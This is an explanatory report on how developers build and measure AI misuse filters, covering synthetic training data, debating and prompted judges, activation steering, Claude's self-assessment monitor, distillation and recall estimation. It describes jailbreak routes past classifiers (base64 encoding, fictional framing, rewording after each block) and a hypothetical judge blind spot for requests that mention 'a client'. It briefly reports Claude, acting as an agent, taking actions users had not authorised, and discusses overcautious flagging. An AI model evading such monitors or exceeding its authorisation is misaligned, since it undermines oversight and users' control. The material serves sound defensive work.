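Developers have tried several ways to catch bad examples without paying people to read them all. The simplest is a series of filters. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes six, including ones that check that the content fits the label, reject harmless examples that contain usable instructions, and remove refusals. A judge model also rewrites examples that depart from the rules.

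Refusals were harder to find in languages other than English. A filter that searched for English phrases let through a refusal in Swahili, which ended up in the data labelled as a harmless prompt. The developers replaced it with a filter that compares the meaning of each text with that of 16 standard refusals. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, refusals in various languages scored 0.85–0.95 and real content scored 0.40–0.61, so a cutoff of 0.72 separated them well.

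Another check used a model to confirm that translated harmful prompts kept their original intent. In its first test in Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, and the developers turned the check off for several African languages. Automatic checks may therefore be least reliable in the languages where the generator also makes the most mistakes.

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a debate between models to check labels for custom policies, such as a ban on giving health advice. The software picks a label at random and asks a generator model for a borderline example that fits it. An "advocate" then defends the label, and two judges have up to two rounds to reach a consensus on whether it is correct. If they don't both accept the intended label, the generator rewrites the example using their objections. The software discards the example after too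 many failed attempts.

One generated reply explained what a vaccine adjuvant is, and its intended label was "no health advice". One judge at first disagreed because it counted any health information as advice, but it changed its verdict after reading the other arguments. That change was reasonable, but the advocate always defends the intended label, so it could also persuade a judge to accept a wrong one. GPT-5-mini plays every role, so the advocate and judges are likely to miss the same errors.

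Even so, the check greatly improved accuracy. On a test set labelled by people, a classifier trained on debated examples was 85% accurate, compared with 58% for one trained on unchecked examples. When a single model criticised and revised its own examples, the resulting classifier was 53% accurate, little better than guessing on a balanced test. The experiment doesn't show how much the debate itself contributed, because the unchecked examples weren't rewritten either. Two judges voting independently, with no advocate, might have done nearly as well for less money.

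In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) check whether their synthetic queries are realistic. They built filters at JPMorgan Chase for a financial search engine and a customer service chatbot. Their "discriminator", a language model, compares a real query with a synthetic one and tries to tell which is which. Another model uses the discriminator's explanations to improve the generator's prompt, and the cycle repeats until further changes seem to make little difference.

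Realism matters especially here because the harmless training queries were real and the harmful ones were synthetic. A classifier could score perfectly on such data just by recognising synthetic text. Once deployed, it would see only real queries and flag nothing. Lakara and colleagues therefore tested their filters only on real queries labelled by people.

The table compares the two checks on human-labelled tests. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe messages.

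| Check | Measure | Without the check | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Discriminator, prompt injection | Macro F1 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Discriminator, off-topic questions | Macro F1 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

The off-topic filter improved but was still weak. Its accuracy was 76%, while a filter that let everything through would have scored 77%, because 154 of the 200 test queries were safe.

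A discriminator also can't replace a label check. The real queries are all harmless, so a generator that has to imitate them could succeed by writing harmless queries, which the software would still label harmful. When Lakara and colleagues let the software revise the discriminator's prompt as well, the discriminator drifted from separating real text from synthetic text to separating safe text from harmful text. The two tasks had the same answers in their data, so the scores would not have shown the change. They kept the discriminator's prompt fixed and revised only the generator's.

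### Steering a model towards bad behaviour

Ordinary models may refuse to write harmful examples, as GPT-4o did for the team that labelled harmful advice. Activation steering changes the model's internal activations while it writes, so it doesn't depend on a persuasive prompt. In its simplest form, a developer takes pairs of texts, one showing the unwanted behaviour (*x*⁺) and one not (*x*⁻), and averages the difference between the model's activations *h* on them:

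*v* = average of [*h*(*x*⁺) − *h*(*x*⁻)]

While the model writes, the software then adds a multiple of this vector to the activations:

*h* → *h* + λ*v*

A larger λ pushes the model harder towards the behaviour.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tested whether text generated by steering a model makes good training data for detecting four behaviours: contradicting a source document, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, they replaced the real positive examples in a training set with steered ones, kept the real negatives, and tested the resulting detector on real text. They compared it with a detector whose positive examples came from a model prompted to misbehave.

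Of the 112 detectors trained on steered data, only 29 beat the detector trained on prompted data for the same behaviour. Of these, 19 were for contradicting a source, eight for sycophancy and two for hallucination. Including a further experiment that steered one layer of the model at a time, the total was 41 of 136. The best steered detector beat the prompted one for every behaviour except toxicity, but steering had an advantage in this comparison because each behaviour had 28 steered detectors and only one prompted detector.

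Stronger steering produced the behaviour more reliably but made the outputs less coherent and more alike. The researchers measured the variety of a whole dataset by how far software could compress it, since repetitive text compresses well. In seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour, variety fell as steering increased. It fell less within individual replies, so someone reading a few might not notice the problem.

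Steering also changed the length of replies. As λ increased, the smaller model mostly wrote shorter replies and the larger one wrote longer ones. The negatives kept their natural length, so a detector could learn to treat short replies as sycophantic. It would then do badly on real text, where length may have little to do with flattery.

Deshpande and colleagues suggest choosing λ by the harmonic mean of three scores, for success (*s*), coherence (*c*) and diversity (*d*):

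3 / (1/*s* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

This score is low if any of its three components is low. In the main experiment, it correlated only moderately with the detectors' performance, at 0.49 or less. Steering success alone was a worse guide, because more successful steering tended to produce worse detectors. The score can help a developer discard poor settings, but the developer still needs to test the detector on real examples.

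Steering also requires labelled data. The researchers used 456 labelled examples for each behaviour, half of them positive, to calculate the vectors and tune the settings. A developer with no known examples of a harm couldn't calculate *v*.

### What the rules leave out

Some developers hope that synthetic data will remove the labelling bottleneck, and it does remove much of the work. Mazza and Levi trained each of their filters on 1,000 examples generated from a written policy and at most 30 unlabelled seeds, so nobody had to search through millions of conversations to find positives.

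A generator only produces more examples of what its rules and seeds already cover. The rules in *HaloGuard 1.0* have 2,940 subcategories, with an average of about 428 records each. If the rules omit a kind of harm, raising that average to 4,000 would probably do little to help the filter recognise it.

To make the generated prompts sound natural, the HaloGuard developers imitated real ones from existing datasets, including about 50,000 records from WildGuard and 5,000 from ToxicChat. The larger HaloGuard model's biggest leads over other open filters were on tests from those two datasets. The developers didn't use the test portions, but training on similar prompts may explain some of the advantage.

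Rules can also fail to cover some harmless content. The improved classifier from Sharma and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers attribute these errors to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry, and larger classifiers made fewer of them. The harmless rules may also have contributed, because they deal mostly with everyday, industrial and school chemistry. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a similar gap when there were many news stories about nuclear weapons.

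Gaps in the harmful examples are harder to notice because nobody complains about a missed attack. Cunningham and colleagues needed further adversarial testing to find two classes of attack that got past the older classifiers. Their test data excluded exchanges from any red-teamer whose work was used in training, which suggests Anthropic had trained on some human attacks as well as synthetic ones.

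A synthetic test set is unlikely to expose these gaps. In three of the four tasks that Mazza and Levi studied, their trained models scored higher on synthetic tests than on tests labelled by people. The best health advice filter was wrong on 1% of synthetic examples but 11% of those labelled by people. GPT-4.1, which wasn't trained on similar text, was wrong on 3% and 15%, so such training doesn't explain the whole difference. Synthetic examples may be clearer because the generator wrote each one to fit a label.

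A developer can also use the rules that produced the training data to check a benchmark's labels. The HaloGuard developers reviewed 1,420 disagreements between their models and public benchmarks, and concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 731 of them. Correcting those labels lowered the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Many of the corrections are probably fair. For example, one benchmark had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. But the developers used the same rules to decide which label was right. If those rules overlook a harm, the developers will count the filter's misses as benchmark errors.

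Supporters of this approach can reply that a rulebook doesn't have to be complete, because developers can update it in hours. Sharma and colleagues say they adapted their classifiers quickly, without collecting data by hand, whenever they noticed a weakness during development, but they don't say how long each update took. The smaller HaloGuard model took eight hours to train on two graphics processors, and the larger one took 31 hours. A developer who already knows what to change could therefore plausibly update a small filter within a day or two.

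Knowing what to change can take much longer than generating the training examples. Anthropic already had a synthetic pipeline when it narrowed its biology classifier for Fable 5, yet rewriting the rules took several weeks. When a harm is unanticipated, someone also has to discover it before anyone can write a rule. The developer then needs real examples of the harm to check whether the update worked, since a test generated from the new rule would mostly show whether the filter had learned the rule.

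## Using a general model as the judge

If language models can write training examples and check each other's labels, a developer might skip the training set and ask a capable model directly whether a message breaks the rules. Such a prompted classifier has already learned what ransomware is from its general training, so it may need no labelled examples of it. If it is accurate enough and cheap enough to run, a shortage of labels would hardly limit safety filters.

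### A plain question against specialised products

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested this idea in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* with a benchmark called BELLS. It sorts prompts by how harmful they are (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether the request is direct or uses a jailbreak. It has 990 direct prompts, split equally between the three levels of harm, and more than 5,000 adversarial variants. Some variants encode the request, for instance in base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of characters. Others put it inside a fictional scenario, or come from an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

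The researchers asked six general models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, with no policy and no examples. They compared them with five specialised products, using a score that an accompanying post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, defines as follows:

score = 0.25 × recall on direct prompts + 0.25 × recall on jailbreaks + 0.5 × (1 − false positive rate)

The table shows four of the general models, then four of the products.

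| System | Recall, direct prompts | Recall, jailbreaks | False positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
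| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The two recall headings in the paper's table seem to be swapped, because LLM Guard's recall on direct prompts is near zero in the paper's results by category. The table above corrects this.

All six general models beat all five products, but the comparison is partly unfair because LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are jailbreak detectors and aren't meant to flag blunt requests. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter has to handle every kind of threat. LLM Guard also missed some jailbreaks, and its recall fell to zero on requests encoded in base64.

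NeMo is also a prompted classifier, but it uses the older GPT-3.5 with a much more elaborate prompt. It caught as many direct prompts as GPT-4 but wrongly flagged 19% of the benign ones. These false alarms account for about four-fifths of the gap between their scores, so the better model helped mainly by recognising benign prompts.

A fairer comparison is with Llama Guard 4, which Meta built for content moderation. The researchers tested it only on direct prompts, where its recall averaged about 63% across 11 categories of harm, compared with about 85% for GPT-4. But it caught 47% of prompts seeking expert advice, while no general model caught more than 30% and DeepSeek V3 caught 3%. These figures are rough because each category had only about 30 prompts. A plausible reason for the reversal is that the general models had no operator's policy to apply, and whether a filter should block a request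 for expert advice depends heavily on that policy.

The benchmark also needed labels. GPT-4 sorted the prompts, and two AI safety experts then reviewed the results. The researchers kept a separate evaluation set for GPT-4, but the way GPT-4 classifies harm may still have influenced the labels, which would help explain why it ranked first.

Mariaccia and colleagues ran these tests in January and February 2025, so the general models they used are now several generations old, and their error rates are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. Specialised classifiers have also advanced since then, and BELLS did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which outsiders couldn't test.

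### Cost and over-flagging

A reader commenting on the post objected that having a model monitor itself on every query roughly doubles the cost of running the service. The reader argued that developers already know more compute improves detection but don't think it's worth the price. The researchers replied that using a smaller model to monitor a larger one could add perhaps 10% to the cost, though they hadn't tried it.

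Developers can also reserve the expensive judge for suspicious traffic. Anthropic says the first stage of its two-stage system can raise many false alarms because a flag there doesn't lead directly to a refusal. If the first stage passed on 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's probe did, and judging an exchange cost as much as producing it, the judge would add about 5.5% to the cost of running the model. But the first stage is usually a trained classifier, which needs its own labels, and the exchanges it doesn't flag never reach the judge.

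The other objection is that prompted models often flag too much, because they can generate a far-fetched scenario in which almost any request causes harm. The benign prompts in BELLS may be too obviously benign to show this. Even GPT-4's false-positive rate of 1.5% would be high for a filter that blocks replies. Out of a million harmless messages, it would block 15,000, whereas a filter with a rate of 0.05%, the share of live traffic that Anthropic's trained system flagged, would block 500.

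### Giving the model a policy to read

A written policy should help with both the missing definition and the excess caution. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available models that take a policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies to the content, and output a verdict. For example, a gaming forum could write a policy against posts about cheating, and a review site could write one against fake reviews.

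A conventional classifier infers the rules from labelled examples, so changing the policy means relabelling and retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy, which the developer can edit directly. For example, Anthropic decided to allow searches for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. An operator using a policy-reading model could have made the same change by editing a sentence or two, though someone would still have had to check that the model applied the new rule as intended.

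Human labels did go into making these models. OpenAI first developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The experts' labels taught the model how to apply a policy, a skill that it can use again when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the results with those of general models given the same policies:

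| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column look alarmingly low because OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the human label under all of them. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. The extra training raised the larger gpt-oss model's score by 14 percentage points on this test but by less than three on either public dataset. It seems to have helped most with applying several detailed rules at once.

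OpenAI's table contains no conventional classifier. The company says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks, but it gives no figures. Pareto's small classifier for harmful advice beat a prompted GPT-4o, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim.

Newer results are more favourable to general models. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a policy-reading filter with 4 billion parameters and compares it with larger models and several conventional trained filters. Across all tasks, AdaGuard had an F1 of 90.3, against 90.5 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and 90.3 for Gemma-4-26B, a general model not trained as a filter. On tasks where the policy was supplied at run time, AdaGuard scored 88.2, higher than every other dedicated filter but below Gemma's 88.8. Specialised training therefore produced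 a smaller model that is cheaper to host but no more accurate than the best general model.

A good average score doesn't prove that a model is following the policy, because most policies require the same verdict on most content. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image filters with pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right, so a model that ignores the policy scores zero. SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, a specialised image filter, scored 62.5 for overall performance on one group of policies but only 39.5 on a group with unfamiliar definitions. A developer could test a text filter similarly by checking whether its verdict on a request to find a software flaw changes when the rule changes, though someone would have to label each request under both versions of the rule.

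Reading a policy for every message is also slow. OpenAI says that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, its Safety Reasoner runs only on content that small topic classifiers flag.

### Letting the model assess its own conversation

Anthropic found a way to avoid most of this cost. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that runs after each of Claude's replies. The software adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation, and Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason.

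A separate judge would have to process the whole conversation again, along with a long policy. Claude has just processed the conversation, and its calculations are still stored in memory, in what is called the KV cache. It therefore only has to process the short instruction and generate about ten tokens. The Chinese outlet AI寒武纪 puts the added compute at under 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate classifiers (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, 2026).

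On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Because the reference is another model's judgement, these figures measure how far the two models agree. AI寒武纪 instead reports them as shares of all violations caught.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, it catches 624. It may also catch anywhere from none to all of the other 200, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The stronger classifier's misses also distort the false positive rate, because any that self-assessment correctly flags are counted as false alarms.

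Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the other model. One review found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to NCMEC. Another Chinese outlet, 新智元, reports in *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026) that more than half of the offending organisations found through self-assessment hadn't triggered any other safeguard in the previous month. These cases show that the method finds misuse that trained classifiers miss, but not how much misuse both miss.

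About a third of the flags concerned behaviour that Anthropic's existing rules didn't cover, according to 新智元. Some of this behaviour was clearly worth finding, such as cases where Claude, working as an agent, took actions the user hadn't authorised. But a flag outside the rules could also be an overcautious model's mistake, and only a person can decide whether it is a mistake or a real problem.

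O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model judging the conversation is the one that a jailbreak may just have fooled. A small separate classifier may understand less, but the attacker's prompt hasn't already persuaded it to cooperate. In BELLS, models often answered prompts that they classified as harmful when asked separately, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actions and verdicts conflicted on about 30% of prompts. A model that agrees to help may therefore still be able to recognise the harm. But those models judged the prompt in a fresh conversation, so the result only partly answers O'Shei's objection.

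Anthropic has tested self-assessment more directly. Its training data included conversations in which Claude complied with a harmful request and then reported this in an assessment. In a test on 24 forbidden tasks, self-assessment flagged 21 of the transcripts when it ran silently. When it was used to block replies, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they learned from each block which wording to change. Anthropic uses self-assessment to monitor misuse, grouping the flags by organisation every night for its staff to review.

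### Copying a large judge into a small filter

Claude learned to write these assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, through distillation. In distillation, a developer gives a large judge the full policy, has it label many examples, and trains a smaller or cheaper model to reproduce its labels. The trained model doesn't need to read the policy, and the developer pays for the large judge only once per training example.

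Anthropic had Mythos Preview read its safety policies and write more than a thousand matched pairs of violations and hard negatives. One pair contrasted scanning a hospital's internal network with a student's question about how a vulnerability works. In the first stage of training, Claude learned to reproduce a teacher model's assessments. In the second, it assessed simulated conversations and earned rewards on six criteria, including choosing the right category and giving a priority score close to the teacher's.

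The student can generalise to subjects missing from its training data. When Anthropic removed all the examples of cyberattacks or fraud, recall on the missing subject hardly fell. A more capable student also learns better. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall was about 16% for the smallest of four models, 44% and 53% for the middle two, and 96% for the largest. A very small filter distilled from a judge could therefore miss much of what the judge would catch.

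A teacher's random mistakes mostly average out in training, but its consistent ones don't. Suppose the judge treats any request that mentions "a client" as an authorised security test. It then labels every such request in the training set 0, and the small filter learns that mentioning a client makes an attack acceptable. More examples from the same judge would only reinforce the mistake. AI寒武纪 lists this among the method's weaknesses, since Claude can't be expected to detect harms that its teacher misses.

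If the developer also uses the judge to test the filter, the results won't show the mistake. The judge labels the attack harmless, the filter lets it through, and the test counts this as a correct decision. Anthropic's 78% could have the same problem if the stronger classifier was Mythos Preview or a closely related model, because the figure would then partly measure how well Claude had copied its teacher model.

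### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose a developer runs a large judge and a small filter on 1,000 messages and finds that they agree on 950, or 95%. People then label all 1,000 messages carefully, with these results:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter right | 870 | 25 | 895 |
| Filter wrong | 25 | 80 | 105 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Each model is right 89.5% of the time, although the developer had measured 95%. Each makes 105 mistakes, 80 of them on the same messages. With only two possible labels, two models that are both wrong must agree, so every shared mistake raises the measured score. If the models had made mistakes independently at the same rate, both would have been wrong on only about 11 messages, and they would have agreed on about 81%.

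A common way to save reviewers' time is to send them only the messages on which two models disagree. Here they would read 50 messages and correct one model's mistake on each, but the 80 mistakes that both models made would stay in the data. To find those, reviewers would have to sample the messages on which the models agree, where about one label in 12 is wrong.

Real models do share many mistakes, although the overlap in the example is invented. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly known link between the two. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, so replacing both judges with more accurate ones may reduce the number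 of mistakes but increase the share that comparing the judges can't reveal.

Taking a majority vote of several models doesn't reliably improve on using one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it. The BELLS researchers raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94% with a vote of three models from different companies, but they tested only 100 prompts, so the gain comes from a few prompts. Voting is most useful when the models make different mistakes, and a developer needs correct labels to find out whether they do.

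### Which labels a judge replaces

A prompted judge can replace most of the labels that a developer would otherwise buy for training, and much of the relabelling after a policy change. It can also cover more traffic than a human team could read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. At two minutes each, reading them all would take one person more than 2,000 years of full-time work, but a model could screen them and leave people to read the flagged ones.

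Operators who use a general model as the judge still need human labels, mostly for testing. They need them to measure the judge's errors on their own policy, including errors that other models share. Estimating how much harm the judge misses on live traffic takes a great many labels. A new policy also needs new test cases near its boundaries, though hundreds may be enough, compared with the tens of thousands of examples a training set would have needed. For specialised subjects, experts have to supply the labels, because a judge without the relevant knowledge can't be used to find its own mistakes.

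A judge cannot tell from the text alone whether the penetration tester has a client's permission, but it can use that fact if the operator supplies it. For example, Anthropic's self-assessment instruction can include a note that a user is authorised to study a particular open-source system. Claude then accepts work on that system but still flags attacks on anything else. A conventional classifier would need a separate input for such exceptions and training examples that showed how to use it. With a prompted judge, someone has to verify the authorisation once, but reviewers do not have to label the conversations that depend on it.

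## Measuring a filter when harm is rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | About 10,090 | About 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%, so more than 99% of the flags are wrong. To make half of them right, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.0009% without losing any recall.

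Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is not a useful measure here because a filter that flagged nothing would have a higher accuracy (99.999%) than this filter does (99.9%).

Reviewing all 10,090 flags would take about 340 hours at two minutes each. The review would establish the filter's precision and its false positive rate, which is 0.1% whether the day's traffic contained 100 harmful conversations or 3,000. It would not establish recall, which would be very different in those two cases, because reviewers can't tell from the flags alone how many harmful conversations the filter missed.

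### Misses that stay unseen

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have failed to return, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the evaluation data come from the same decision system someone wants to improve.

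Reviewers can read the conversations a filter didn't flag if its operator has kept them, whereas nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The obstacle is the number of conversations they would have to read.

Operators hear about some misses from users or outside researchers, but these reports can be misleading. If the reports cover two of the ten misses, the operator knows of 92 harmful conversations, and recall appears to be 98%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found that confirmed user reports at Pinterest correlate only weakly with how much violating content people see.

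A random check of unflagged traffic avoids this bias, but finding no harm is weak evidence unless the sample is very large. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random unflagged conversations and find no harm. If a share *p* of unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 / 10,000, so that is the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence. This shortcut, 3 divided by the sample size, is called the rule of three. At that limit, a day's unflagged traffic would contain about 3,000 harmful conversations that the filter missed.

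| Random unflagged conversations, none harmful | Misses a day, upper limit | Recall, lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 3,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | About 300 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | About 30 | 75% |

A sample of 10,000 also has only a 1% chance of containing any of the ten misses, and finding none wouldn't let the operator rule out a recall of 3%.

Comparing two filters' recall is much easier than measuring the recall of either one. Suppose the old filter catches 90 harmful conversations and a new one catches 94 on the same day's traffic. Reviewers can establish these counts by reading only the conversations that at least one filter flagged. The new filter's recall is then 94/90 times the old one's, or about 4% higher in relative terms, however many harmful conversations both missed.

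### Labels needed to estimate recall

Suppose the operator wants to know recall to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence. If reviewers had a random sample of *n* harmful conversations, the standard error of the estimated recall *R* would be √(*R*(1 − *R*)/*n*). The 95% margin *w* is 1.96 times that, which gives

*n* = 1.96² × *R*(1 − *R*) / *w*² = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

Because only one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 13.8 million random conversations, more than a full day's traffic, to find 138 harmful ones. This would take one person about 230 years and, at the illustrative $0.50 a label, cost $6.9 million. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) derive the same relationship in *Needle in a Haystack*, with the number of labels growing in proportion to *R*(1 − *R*) / (*w*²ε), where ε is the prevalence. If harm becomes ten times rarer, the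 measurement costs ten times as much.

Reviewing every flag first helps little. The operator then knows that the filter catches 90 harmful conversations a day and only has to estimate how many it misses. To measure recall to within five points, the operator has to estimate the ten daily misses to within about 5.5, which requires finding about 12 misses. Only about one in a million unflagged conversations is a miss, so reviewers still have to read about 12 million of them.

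### Sampling by score band

The filter's scores can reduce this number. Most misses probably score just below the threshold, so reviewers can sample that band heavily and the rest lightly. Each band then has to count according to its true size. If band *b* contains *N*ᵦ conversations, and reviewers read *n*ᵦ of them and find *h*ᵦ harmful, then

estimated misses = sum over bands of *N*ᵦ × *h*ᵦ / *n*ᵦ

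In the running example, suppose reviewers have checked every flag and can produce another two million labels over a month. The split of the ten misses between bands is invented.

| Score band, unflagged | Conversations a day | True misses a day | Labels | Misses found | Estimated misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 6 | 100,000 | 30 | 6 |
| Middle | 200,000 | 3 | 400,000 | 6 | 3 |
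| Low | About 9.77 million | 1 | 1,500,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is nine misses a day, so estimated recall is 90 / 99, or 91%, which is close to the true value. If reviewers had spread the same two million labels evenly over unflagged traffic, they would have found about two misses instead of 36, and the standard error would have been more than twice as large.

The low band remains a problem even though it receives three-quarters of the labels. Reviewers found no misses in 1.5 million conversations from that band, but by the rule of three there could still be up to about 20 a day, which would put recall at 76%. If they had found one, it would have represented 6.5 misses a day and lowered estimated recall to 85%. Score bands work well for near misses, but an attack that gets a very low score takes almost as many labels to find as before.

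*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests the same method on a tool that finds paragraphs about wages. Its developers drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and reweighted the results. The average recall estimate was almost the same as with random sampling (0.951 versus 0.952), but the spread of the estimates fell from 0.034 to 0.014.

An operator can also give every conversation its own chance of selection instead of using bands. Each selected conversation *i* gets a weight *w*ᵢ, equal to its share of traffic divided by its chance of selection. With this weighting, a form of the estimator in *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) gives recall:

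estimated recall = (sum of *w*ᵢ over harmful conversations that the filter flagged) / (sum of *w*ᵢ over all harmful conversations)

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues select each item with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, so even the lowest-scoring items can be chosen. For three kinds of violation, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone.

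Relying too heavily on the scores can make estimates less precise. In the researchers' simulation, using the unmodified score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unmodified score, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights. Less accurate scores also made the estimates less precise, but did not bias them.

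### Active testing

With fixed bands, the labels reviewers assign don't affect which examples are selected next. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) update the selection after each label. Their method selects the examples most likely to reveal the classifier's mistakes but, unlike active learning, leaves the classifier unchanged.

A second model, the surrogate, estimates how likely the filter is to be wrong about each conversation, and the software picks conversations with probabilities in proportion to those estimates. Suppose reviewers will label *n* of *N* conversations, and the *m*th one chosen had a probability *q*ₘ of being picked at that step. Its loss *L*ₘ is 1 if it is a miss and 0 otherwise. The estimator is

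estimated miss share = (1/*n*) × sum of *v*ₘ*L*ₘ

*v*ₘ = 1 + [(*N* − *n*) / (*N* − *m*)] × [1 / ((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1]

If every remaining conversation is equally likely to be picked, every weight is 1 and the formula is an ordinary average. When *n* is much smaller than *N*, a conversation with a tenth of the usual chance of being picked gets a weight of about 10. Multiplying the miss share by the day's traffic gives the number of misses, which is used to calculate recall as before.

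The choice of surrogate matters most. An operator could save computation by using the filter itself, but Kossen and colleagues generally advise against this because the surrogate's predictions could then never differ from those of the model under test. If the filter gives a request to falsify a water plant's gauges a score of 0.04, a surrogate that gives it the same score will rarely send it to reviewers. A different type of model is more likely to select it, and the operator can also train the surrogate on the new test labels.

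The evidence for these methods comes from easier problems than this one. Kossen and colleagues tested their method on datasets such as CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, where mistakes are far more common than one in a million. Marchant and Rubinstein's adaptive method had at most a tenth of the squared error of random sampling on one task of matching database records, but random sampling was competitive where the classes were more balanced. Their method tends to help most when the classifier's initial scores are poor, since there is less to learn from new labels when the scores are already good.

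### Correcting a cheap judge with human labels

A language model could label everything. Dobi and colleagues report that labels from a language model cost Pinterest about 95% less than human labels. At the illustrative price, 13.8 million labels would then cost about $350,000 instead of $6.9 million, and a large company might well pay the lower amount.

The judge's errors then become the main difficulty. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it will flag about 13,800 harmless conversations and at most 138 harmful ones. People could check all of these for about $7,000, but they still wouldn't know how many harmful conversations the judge had missed, so the recall they calculated would probably be too high.

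Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, for a judge whose error rates are known:

harmful share = (share the judge marks − judge's false positive rate) / (judge's recall − judge's false positive rate)

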